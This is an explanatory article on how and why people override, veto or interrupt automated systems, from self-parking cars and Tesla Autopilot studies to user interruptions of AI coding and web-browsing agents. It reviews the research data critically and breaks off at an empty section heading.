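# Human override and veto in automated systems: when people want to step in, and what interruption costs them

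## What are an override, a veto and an interruption?

In an override, a person replaces an automated system's action or decision with their own. In a veto, a person blocks something the system is about to do and need not put anything in its place. Automated machinery has long allowed both. A driver overrides cruise control by braking, and a pilot overrides the autopilot by taking back control of the aircraft. Overrides and vetoes now also matter in software that flags suspected benefit fraud or reorders warehouse stock, and in AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with several steps, such as editing code or buying a ticket.

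The usual reason for letting a person step in is that situations arise that nobody foresaw when the automation was designed. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, gives this reason and adds that automation is especially poor at detecting its own failures. Bainbridge (1983) starts from a paradox, borrowed from Bibby and colleagues, that even highly automated systems such as electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them.

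Intervention is the general word for any human act that changes an automated process while it runs. Overrides, vetoes and interruptions are all interventions. In an interruption, a person halts an automated task before it has finished, whether or not it later resumes. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) uses "intervention" more narrowly, to mean a user's action during the use of an automated system that "initiates a diversion from the predefined behavior". It adds separately that the automated routines must resume, either after a certain time or when the user gives an explicit signal. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) later defined an intervention as changing the process only temporarily, which excludes switching a machine off for good.

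### A car that parks itself

Schmidt and Herrmann use the term "granularity of control" for the number of actions a person needs to get the desired effect. When parking a conventional car, the driver checks the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver only chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre. In a fully autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a space without help. An intervention usually moves the person back towards finer-grained control for a while.

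Suppose the driver sees a group of preschool children coming along the pavement. She stops the car, waits until they have passed and lets it carry on. This is only an interruption, because she has not replaced any of the car's decisions. Resuming is easy because the half-parked car is its own checkpoint, a saved state from which an interrupted task can continue. (Software often has no checkpoint unless somebody has built one in.) Whether she can leave the car there depends on where it has stopped. It is probably in a safe state, a condition in which a halted system causes no harm, if it is halfway into a space on a quiet street, but not if it is across a lane of traffic.

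Now suppose the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel and steer for a moment. This is a takeover, because she assumes direct control of the task, and also an override, because her steering replaces the car's. If she then lets the assistant finish parking, engineers call the return of control a handback. If she switches the assistant off and parks the car herself, she has disengaged it, a term used mostly for driving automation.

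Herrmann imagines that the driver could spare the tree with less effort by telling the car, for this one manoeuvre, to change direction farther from the obstacle. She overrides a single decision, and the car still does all the steering. Herrmann also describes a driver who stands between the tree and the car, so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner, and another who presses a button each time the car ought to change direction. The tree survives in every case, but the cases differ in whether the driver changes what the car senses, what it decides or what it does.

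A veto fits most naturally at an earlier point, when the car is still choosing where to park. *From Interaction to Intervention* (Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, 2018) mentions a driver who does not want an autonomous car to park in a certain spot or area. If the car announces its choice and she only rejects it, she has vetoed it, and the software has to look for another space. If she also picks a different space herself, she has overridden it. The distinction matters in practice because a person vetoing a proposal only needs to know that it is bad, which is often much easier than knowing what would be good.

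Finally, she could press an emergency stop, which shuts the whole system down and requires a restart. After a milder intervention, the automation stays active in the background, ready to take the task up again. Herrmann argues that people are reluctant to press the button because restarting is burdensome, so they let a doubtful process run on or find an unofficial way around it. Herrmann supports this with examples but no measurements. In one example, emergency braking assistants in trucks sometimes brake when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch the assistant off, having no way to interrupt it briefly, and then forget to switch it on again, which leaves them without protection for the rest of the trip.

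There is one more boundary to draw, between an intervention and a reconfiguration, which is a lasting change to how the system behaves. Herrmann illustrates it with the office coffee machine. A knob that adds water to a single cup is a means of intervening, and the next person in the queue still gets the usual coffee. If the same knob changes every later cup, it reconfigures the machine, and a colleague who does not know this gets a surprise. A driver who has to save the same tree every evening outside her own house would do better to change the settings. (Herrmann also sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand.)

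### The ten-level scale

How far a person can step in depends on how much the machine does before it involves anyone. The standard scale for describing this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from full manual control to full automation in ten steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it as part of a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The middle column below paraphrases the scale as the National Research Council printed it, and the right-hand column adds what each level leaves to the person.

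| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or ignoring it, then acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoing before the time runs out |
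| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Possibly never knowing |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most for overrides and vetoes. At level 5, the car shows the driver a parking space and does not move until she confirms it. At level 6, it shows her the space, perhaps with a ten-second countdown, and parks there unless she objects. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the last moment she can block the action. At level 7, the car parks and then sends a message to her phone.

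The first two designs may look almost alike on a screen, but they treat silence in opposite ways. If a driver is busy with a phone call and never looks at the display, the car will still be standing in the road at level 5, but at level 6 it will have parked, possibly on top of the tree's roots. Either failure can be the worse one, because a missed approval causes a delay, while a missed veto lets the car act on a proposal despite any mistakes in it.

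At level 7, according to the National Research Council, the operator receives the information but cannot influence the decision, and so can no longer prevent the action. The information can still be useful if the operator can undo the result or change what comes next. For example, it is easier to move a badly parked car than to take back an email that an agent has already sent.

The scale describes one decision at a time, while a real task contains many. The same car may wait for approval of the parking space (level 5) and then turn its wheels dozens of times without asking or reporting anything. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this by separating four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own degree of automation. The scale also has no level for a person who interrupts an action already under way. The driver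 who stops for the children has neither approved nor vetoed anything, and she has not merely learned of the result afterwards.

The right level of automation depends on the task. The National Research Council supposes that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2, if they wanted the robot at all. An aircraft pilot picks the level to suit the manoeuvre.

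### Consent, exception and the loop

Aviation researchers have shorter names for two of these arrangements. Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, uses both terms and contrasts them with full automation. It defines management by exception more loosely than level 6 of the scale, requiring only that the automation can start actions on its own initiative. The label therefore covers some systems that announce each action and allow time for a veto, and others that act while somebody watches, which gives that person a chance to interrupt the action but not to veto it beforehand.

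Consent is now also used in AI agents. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building them, describes a component that pauses an agent before it calls a tool, for example to run a command, and asks a person to approve the call. If the person refuses, the component cancels the call. Calls that the developer has allowed in advance, or that already count as trusted, go through without a question, so a single agent can work by consent for some actions and with no check for others. This spares the user many questions, which matters because a person who faces a long run of mostly harmless requests may stop reading them, a decline in attention called approval fatigue.

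People also describe these arrangements by where the person is relative to the "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop can intervene in every cycle, like the driver who confirms each step. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. For much automation, Schmidt and Herrmann see no point in staying in the loop while operations run as the user expects. Herrmann notes a similar point in the European Union's ethics guidelines, that intervention in every cycle is sometimes neither possible nor desirable.

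"Out of the loop" has two meanings. It can describe a design that gives the person no part, as at the top of the ten-level scale. In the research it more often describes the state of mind of a supervisor who is officially on the loop and still has every control, but no longer follows the task closely enough to take it over well. This can happen to busy supervisors as well as idle ones. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, warns that a user who must devote a lot of attention to adjusting or monitoring the automation loses touch with minute-to-minute operations.

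### What makes an override usable

For that reason the presence of a button settles very little. Before an override can work, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system must then obey. All of this has to fit into the time available:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time available*

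The time available for a veto is the veto window, and for an interruption it is the time left before the harm occurs. Suppose a car is reversing at one metre per second towards a child four metres behind it, which leaves four seconds. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to look up, one second to grasp what is happening, half a second to decide and half a second to press the stop button. The car then has half a second, and half a metre, to stop. If she looked up one second later, the car would hit the child before she pressed the button.

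Of the conditions for intervention, Herrmann and colleagues worry most about whether the user can recognise in time that an intervention is necessary, and is attentive enough to do so. Schmidt and Herrmann note, from the experience of airline pilots, that people find it hard to monitor a system that works without trouble for a long time and then react in a crisis.

Understanding covers both the situation and the state of the automation. If the car heads for the tree, the driver may want to know whether the cause is sensors that cannot detect that kind of hazard, software that has misread good data, or dirt on a camera. She can avoid the tree without knowing the cause, but she needs to know it to judge whether to trust the car next time. She also has to know whether she or the car is in control. Herrmann and colleagues cite the 2013 crash landing of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco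 to show why people need a clear view of this at all times.

Deciding whether to override a system takes judgment, and often the organisation's support, as well as time. Herrmann describes a plant in which software recommends replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The operator has to judge whether the pump is about to fail and whether the expense is justified. False alarms are common when such systems are new, but even an operator who is sure that the alarm is false may hesitate. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject the software's result only if their organisation backs them.

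Whether a person can override a system depends on where the control is. A driver can use the brake pedal from her seat, but not after she has got out to watch the car park itself from the pavement. Herrmann and colleagues add that people must be able to start an intervention quickly enough for it to take effect in time.

An override can fail because the system misinterprets what the person wants. Schmidt and Herrmann ask whether a driver who presses the accelerator in an autonomous car and then lets go wants to slow down or to give control of the speed back to the automation. If the designer and the driver answer differently, the car will respond promptly but do the wrong thing. A system may also be designed to limit what a person can override. On the Airbus A320, software keeps the aircraft within set limits of flight, and the crew can override it only by turning off certain flight control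 computers, according to the National Research Council. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits, which the crew can push through. The FAA's standard leans towards soft limits. It recommends that automation should not block a user's action without leaving a way round the block, except when the user has too little time to decide.

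## When do drivers and passengers want to step in?

Drivers often take back control without being prompted by the system. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) sets out the reasons drivers give, based on interviews with 103 people who had used Tesla's Autopilot, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta or both. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates mainly on highways, and FSD Beta extended this to other roads. Despite FSD's name, both are partial automation, so the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. Nordhoff sorted the causes of disengagement into 35 kinds and five groups.

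| What prompts the disengagement | Kinds of cause | Examples | Who disengages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own state or plans | 5 | Fatigue, frustration, embarrassment, a very short trip, a wish to enjoy driving | The driver |
| The driver's view of the automation | 17 | Expected failure, sudden braking, needless lane changes, a wrong route | Mostly the driver |
| The driver's view of other people | 3 | An uneasy passenger, an angry driver behind, a reckless driver alongside | The driver |
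| The car's monitoring of the driver | 3 | Inattention, the wrong amount of force on the wheel, speeding | Mostly the car |
| Conditions the automation cannot handle | 7 | Snow on the cameras, missing lane markings, roundabouts, heavy traffic | Either |

Many of these drivers step in before anything has gone wrong. One took over because the car did not seem about to make a turn, and a passenger said afterwards that it would have turned but had looked scary. Because the driver had taken over, nobody could find out whether the passenger was right. Nordhoff accepts that some of these disengagements may therefore have been unnecessary. A bad experience can also put a driver off using the automation for much longer than one trip. After a Tesla braked from about 80 to 40 miles per hour on a clear interstate, its driver did not use the automation for about a month.

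Some drivers step in, or consider it, because of other people. One thought of switching FSD Beta off before a corner where a woman stood with her dog, fearing the car would make a stupid turn in front of her. Another presses the accelerator at roundabouts because the car stops for no reason and someone is waiting behind. Uneasy passengers can only step in through the driver. One interviewee uses the automation less with family on board because its beeping and sudden corrections upset them, and another's wife had mentioned divorce papers. Nordhoff suggests that drivers may respond by trying the system out alone, which would put more single-occupant cars on the road.

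Drivers sometimes want to take control even when nothing is wrong with the car. One driver did not think a trip around the corner for a sandwich was worth automating, and another switches the automation off in the mountains to enjoy driving.

### How far drivers' own accounts can be trusted

The interviews show the range of reasons but not how common each one is. Nordhoff counted mentions using a program that searched the transcripts for pairs of key terms within ten words of each other, so figures such as 138 for expected failure and 28 for passengers' discomfort are counts of mentions, not drivers.

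A survey gives a better indication of how common these reasons are. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 628 regular users of partial automation, collected between November 2020 and January 2021. 76% agreed that they disengage the automation when they do not trust it, 68% when driving is fun, 26% when they are bored and 22% when they are sleepy.

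These percentages are shares of respondents who agreed with a statement, not shares of all disengagements. A driver who distrusts the car once a year and one who distrusts it every morning can both agree that they switch off the automation when they distrust it. These occasions may be fairly rare, since the same respondents rated their trust in their cars at about 4 out of 5 on average.

Nordhoff and colleagues regard the figure for sleepiness as a serious safety concern, because sleepiness makes a driver less able to supervise the car or take over from it. The survey does not show what the other drivers do when they are tired. Some may leave the automation on as a safety net, and others may not drive at all. One Tesla interviewee drove manually when tired because FSD Beta demanded too much attention.

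Self-report is the best way to learn about a motive like embarrassment, which does not show up in a log of brake presses. But it cannot establish that drivers have named the right cause, or that stepping in made the trip safer. The samples also lean towards enthusiasts. Nordhoff recruited interviewees through online communities, many of them for Tesla owners, and 91% of the interviewees were men. The survey team recruited partly at Tesla charging stations and among Toyota employees, and excluded anyone who used the automation less than monthly. Both samples probably include few people who tried the automation, disliked it and gave it up.

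### Fear of a crash and dislike of the driving

A simulator avoids some of these problems because researchers can repeat the same traffic for every driver and record what each one does. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) did this with 23 participants at the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* The simulated car drove at up to 40 km/h along a residential street with one lane in each direction until it came up behind a stopped vehicle and had to use the oncoming lane to pass.

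The car had conditional automation, which lets the driver look away from the road until the system asks for help. The experimenters told the participants that it would never ask, and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it. They did not mention that the car could handle every situation without help. Each participant met 12 versions of the scene, which differed in the position of the stopped vehicle, the presence of a car in front and the gap in the oncoming traffic. The gap made the largest difference to the number of overrides:

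| Oncoming traffic | Gap | What the automation did | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 400 m | Slowed down and passed without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| Distant | About 266 m | Stopped, waited, then passed | 34 of 92 |
| Near | About 33 m | Stopped, waited, then passed | 15 of 92 |

Participants overrode 57 of the 276 overtaking manoeuvres. They used the brake pedal and the steering wheel, although the accelerator or a button on the wheel would also have switched the automation off. About half of the overrides came as the car approached the stopped vehicle, and another 32% as it moved into the oncoming lane. (The paper's abstract places all the overrides in the approach, which does not fit this breakdown.) In a further 108 cases, participants said they had wanted to intervene but had not. Including these cases, they objected to the car's driving in 60% of the manoeuvres, about three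 times the share they overrode.

Drivers overrode the automation more often when the oncoming car was distant than when it was near, perhaps because they thought there was plenty of time to pass and grew impatient with waiting. They may also have feared that the sensors had missed the oncoming car. Participants did express this fear, and Muslim and colleagues conclude that they overrode the automation because its driving seemed unsafe to them. This would mean they were not trying to force through a manoeuvre that the system had rated too risky.

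I think the conclusion is too simple for the data, though.

The participants' answers suggest that they also wanted to intervene over matters of taste. Asked whether each manoeuvre had been safe, they gave 198 answers that the researchers classed as "safe", 30 as "slightly unsafe" and 48 as "unsafe". Even if all 78 "slightly unsafe" and "unsafe" answers came from the 108 cases in which a participant wanted to intervene but held back, at least 30 of those cases would still involve a manoeuvre that the participant considered safe.

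Twelve participants were confident in the system, two had real worries about safety, and nine felt generally safe but disliked something specific about how the car drove. Complaints included slow lane changes, late returns to the original lane and poorly timed braking. Some drivers intervened because the car kept too far from the stopped vehicle, and others because it came too close. When drivers overtook manually, they generally moved sideways faster than the automation did.

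Fear still accounts for much of the wish to step in. The researchers asked participants whether they had wanted to take control, and coded 216 responses as safety concerns and 192 as a desire for control linked to the car's speed or its reaction to oncoming vehicles. The two motives overlap, since a driver who finds a gap uncomfortably small may not know whether the discomfort is a judgment about risk. All 23 participants were JARI researchers with at least three years' experience in a relevant field, and they may doubt a sensor more readily than other drivers would. Even so, their average trust in automated vehicles rose over the experiment, so overriding particular manoeuvres did not mean rejecting the technology.

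If the trouble is driving style, one remedy is to change it. Muslim and colleagues recommend flexible safety margins like those of human drivers. Peng cautions in a 2024 thesis on comfort in automated cars that human-like driving could make the ride more comfortable in some respects, such as speed, but that human-like lateral jerk (abrupt changes in sideways acceleration) might make people like it less. No single stopping distance would have pleased both the JARI participants who found the car too close and those who found it too far away.

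### A nudge or a takeover

Many faults in an automated car's driving style are too small to be worth taking over for. In an earlier study, Wendy Ju's group at Stanford University noticed that people in an automated car remarked on weaving and clipped corners but never asked for control back. The group suspected that they only wanted to correct the car slightly. Mok, Johns and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Take the Wheel*, a simulator study of 40 adults, mostly students, with an average age of 26.

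The car drove perfectly for half of the drivers, and for the other half it weaved within its lane four times, for ten seconds each time. Every driver could press a button to switch the automation off and drive manually. Half of the drivers could also "influence" the car by gripping the steering wheel. This gave them control until they let go, and the automation then resumed immediately.

Among the drivers whose car weaved, nine of the ten who could influence it intervened, compared with five of the ten who had only the button. Drivers who did not intervene often said the car was not driving badly enough to justify switching it off. All nine who intervened with the influence option gripped the wheel first. So did four of the five who had only the button, even though the wheel had no effect and the experimenters had told them to use the button.

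The groups were small, and the difference between nine and five only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance in the chi-squared test that Mok and colleagues used (p = 0.05). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the same counts. The experimenters had also asked everyone to let the automation do most of the driving, telling them they were helping to train the car, and this may have discouraged people from switching it off.

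A second study put 20 teenagers and 20 people aged 60 to 77 in the weaving car. Seven teenagers intervened with the influence option and six without it, according to the paper's text, though its test statistics fit eight and seven better. Three older drivers intervened with the option and three without it. The evidence that people intervene more when they can nudge the car therefore comes only from the first group of adults. Adults who had the option rated the automation as less safe, probably because the car corrected itself sharply when they let go of the wheel.

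The older drivers all noticed the weaving, but many trusted the car anyway. They rated their own driving in the simulator at 2.80 out of 5 and the automation's at 3.65, and many found the simulator's steering difficult. People who expect to drive worse than the machine have a sensible reason not to take over. Some still wanted a way to correct the car's steering, and four who had only the button tried to steer with the disconnected wheel. The official count misses at least one of these four because it includes only actions that changed the car's movement.

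Mok and colleagues conclude that drivers want shared control, in which the person and the automation act on the car at the same time. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, contrast this with traded control, in which the task passes between them. By that distinction, the influence option was closer to a takeover with an immediate handback than to shared control, since a driver who gripped the wheel had full control of the steering and pedals. The drivers may have liked it because it was easy to start and committed them to nothing afterwards. Tesla drivers have found similar compromises on the road. One interviewee disengages the automation for a difficult intersection and then re-engages it, while another taps the accelerator to get a hesitant car moving.

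### Passengers without a wheel

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined the discomfort of having no say as a passenger in a car without driver controls. Thirty-six people, all with a full or student driving licence, wore virtual-reality headsets and rode through a simulated city and along a highway.

On some rides, passengers had two buttons. "Inform" made a moving car drive more slowly and cautiously, or prompted a stationary car to move off. "Intervene" made a moving car stop, or a stopping car carry on. Both effects wore off after seven seconds, and neither button let the passenger steer or choose another route.

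Every participant took the same three rides in the same order. The first lasted five minutes and had no buttons or explanations. The second, also five minutes, added the buttons. The third lasted ten minutes and added short messages about what the car was doing and why, for example that it was stopping because of an obstacle ahead. Half of the participants read these messages and half heard them. The format made no significant difference to their trust or to how often they pressed the buttons.

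Afterwards, 32 of the 36 participants ranked the ride with buttons and explanations as the least uncomfortable. Twenty-four preferred buttons without explanations to having no control, while 12 preferred no control. One participant said that control without explanations was stressful because it made them feel they had to intervene. Another hardly used the buttons but said having the option gave them "peace of mind".

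Because the rides came in a fixed order, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the buttons. By the third ride, people had grown used to the simulator. On the second, Avgousti had told them to practice pressing the buttons as much as they could, and pressing too often could cause a minor collision, which may itself have made that ride unpleasant. There was also no ride with explanations but without buttons.

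Avgousti reports that the buttons increased trust, but the evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. The 17 participants who spoke well of the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03, against 4.35 for the other 19 (p = 0.047). Avgousti measured trust only after the third ride, when everybody had the buttons, so this compares people who liked them with people who did not. People inclined to trust the car may well be inclined to like its buttons too. Participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation did trust the car more and press the buttons less.

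The buttons reassured people, who also used them, pressing them about seven times on average during the last ride. Avgousti observed that many presses came when the car was safe but closer to something than the passenger liked, such as a stopped van it was overtaking with little room to spare. The same disagreement over margins appeared at JARI. Passengers also had other reasons to object, since the simulated car ignored traffic lights and never used its turn signals. Pressing "Intervene" could also make matters worse, because a car that was stopping for an obstacle would then ignore it and continue.

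Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the closest real-world counterpart to this simulation. Their passengers face real traffic and may want things that Avgousti did not test, such as getting out early or going somewhere else. The car can stop on request once it finds a safe place, and it can change destination without changing how it brakes or steers. Neither option would help a passenger who is happy with the route but wants the car to leave more room around parked vans. For that, Avgousti suggests letting passengers adjust the driving style or safety margins, much like the distance setting on adaptive cruise control.

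## When do users of AI agents step in?

Most of the evidence on how people intervene in AI agents' work comes from programming, where agents were first widely used and software can log every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can follow whole sessions.

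In each turn of a session, the user types a request and the agent works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approve about 93% of these requests, a figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. A user can also turn the requests off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

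Anthropic looked at how both habits vary with the number of sessions a person has had, among users who signed up after 19 September 2025:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes these seemingly conflicting trends to a change in how people supervise an agent once they trust it enough to stop checking its actions. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad command, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch off the approval requests, they can stop a bad command only by watching for it and interrupting. Experienced users have moved from management by consent to the looser kind of management by exception.

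This is plausible, but the switch to full auto-approval could explain the whole increase only if it made users about 20 times as likely to interrupt a turn (assuming that both kinds of session have equally many turns). For example, if users interrupted 21% of turns in sessions with full auto-approval and 1% in all others, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5% when 20% of sessions had auto-approval, and 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9% when 40% did. If the difference is smaller, experienced users must also be interrupting more for other reasons.

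Anthropic suggests that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, or may have learned to recognise when it is going wrong. The curves may also partly reflect who kept using Claude Code. Anthropic published the study five months after the sign-up cutoff, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably differ from the average beginner, and may have done so from the start.

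Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign that people who stop approving actions still monitor the agent. That is probably true of some of them, but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and one cannot tell from the logs how many of those turns they watched or how many mistakes they missed. A low interruption rate is not necessarily a bad sign, either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

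Approving every step also becomes less practical as tasks grow longer. Anthropic examined tool calls, the single actions an agent takes, from agents that its customers had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes found it where there was none.

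### Reasons for interrupting

To find out why people interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, analyse 500,000 interruptions along with the surrounding conversation and group similar reasons together. The most common were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
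| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying the code | 7% |
| To change the requirements during the task | 5% |

The list is not exhaustive, and its shares add up to 68%. The largest category combines mistakes by the agent with omissions in the user's request. For example, a programmer who forgot to mention that the company uses an old version of a database may only notice the omission when the agent starts writing code for the new one.

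The interruption rate is a poor measure of how often an agent goes wrong, because many of the other interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In 14% of cases the user had enough help or wanted to do the next part themselves, like the Tesla drivers who switch off the automation to enjoy a mountain road. The 17% who found Claude slow or excessive resemble the drivers in the JARI simulator who may have grown impatient behind a stopped vehicle.

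Claude could infer users' reasons for stopping the agent only from the session record, which may not show, for example, that a user stopped it to answer the phone. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to check the classifications. All the data came from one company, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic expects that users may keep approving each action for longer in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

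### When the agent stops to ask

Anthropic found that, overall, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly.

Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and seek approval (11%). Anthropic suggests that the agent has some ability to judge its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

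In one independent dataset, however, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%.

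The two studies may have counted questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that Claude Code asks through a dedicated tool, which would leave out questions at the end of ordinary replies. Their sample is also unusual, because all the users were early adopters of a new logging tool and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes it. Neither study's ordering necessarily holds for agents in general.

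Baumann and colleagues also recorded how users responded after the agent finished a turn. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. (A language model classified these responses, whereas the interruptions come directly from the logs.) Users therefore objected after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. Programmers usually lose little by waiting, because the median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds and a bad edit is usually easy to undo. A driver who waits until a manoeuvre is over, however, may be too late to prevent a crash.

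Many of the users' interruptions came when the agent was about to change something. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which it works out what to do before it edits any code. Interrupting at the end of this mode is close to vetoing the plan. The step that ends the mode made up only 0.1% of all tool calls in the data, but it was the last call before 14.7% of the interruptions.

Other users stop an agent that has misunderstood the task. One asked an agent to change a README file, which describes a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

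### Sharing a web browser

The coding studies count interruptions but reveal less about what people do once they have control. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, using an agent that browses the web. Twenty participants in their twenties each completed 20 tasks. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten.

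The agent, CowPilot, was a browser extension that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It highlighted each action it proposed, such as clicking a button or filling in a text box, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. This produced 400 task records with over 4,200 actions.

It is unclear how many of these actions people took themselves. Guo and colleagues count 1,476 human actions, about a third of the total, but their averages per task imply only about 500, or a sixth. Participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records may contain fewer failures than ordinary use would.

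Guo and colleagues count an unbroken run of human steps as one intervention. Suppose an agent is buying shoes and the task takes ten steps. The agent searches a shop in steps 1 to 3. The user sets the price limit and shoe size in steps 4 and 5. The agent then chooses a pair and goes to the checkout in steps 6 to 8, and the user enters the address and pays in steps 9 and 10. There are two interventions, with four human steps and six agent steps:

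| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | Interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Intervention intensity | Human steps ÷ agent steps | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |
| Position | Average of step number ÷ total steps, over the human steps | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.7 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

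The measures reflect different habits. If the user had instead made four separate one-step corrections, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, the intensity would still be 0.67, but the frequency would double to 0.4 and the handback rate would rise to 1. Guo and colleagues calculated the measures for each participant across all of that person's tasks combined.

### Why web users intervene, and in what style

Participants' comments pointed to three reasons for stepping in. They stepped in when the agent made an error, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeating the same useless action. They also stepped in when the agent ignored their preferences, such as a $100 limit on a pair of shoes. Finally, they helped with websites the agent could not handle, including pages with awkward drop-down menus or captchas (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors).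 Guo and colleagues do not say how common each reason was.

Preferences are the hardest of these to deal with in advance, because people do not always know them yet. Some participants asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they cared about the brand only when they watched the agent choose one. A longer instruction would have helped only if they had thought of that preference beforehand.

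Some participants also stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly if an earlier attempt had failed or a mistake would be impossible to undo. The Tesla drivers in the previous section similarly took over because they expected the car to fail.

The researchers then grouped participants by the four measures and described four styles:

| Style | How often the user intervenes | When | What happens afterwards |
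|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late in the task | The user usually keeps control and often finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | No clear pattern | The agent completes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier in the task | The user consistently hands control back |

Users with a collaborative style want to fix one thing and have the agent continue, much as adults in Mok and colleagues' simulator briefly gripped the wheel of a weaving car and then let go. A design that treats every intervention as a takeover will serve these users badly.

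But 20 people may be too few to establish four distinct styles. Guo and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides the data into however many groups the researcher requests, and they requested four. With five people per group on average, replacing a few participants could have shifted the boundaries. The styles are a useful description of these people, but a larger sample would be needed to show whether they are lasting types.

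### Predicting an intervention

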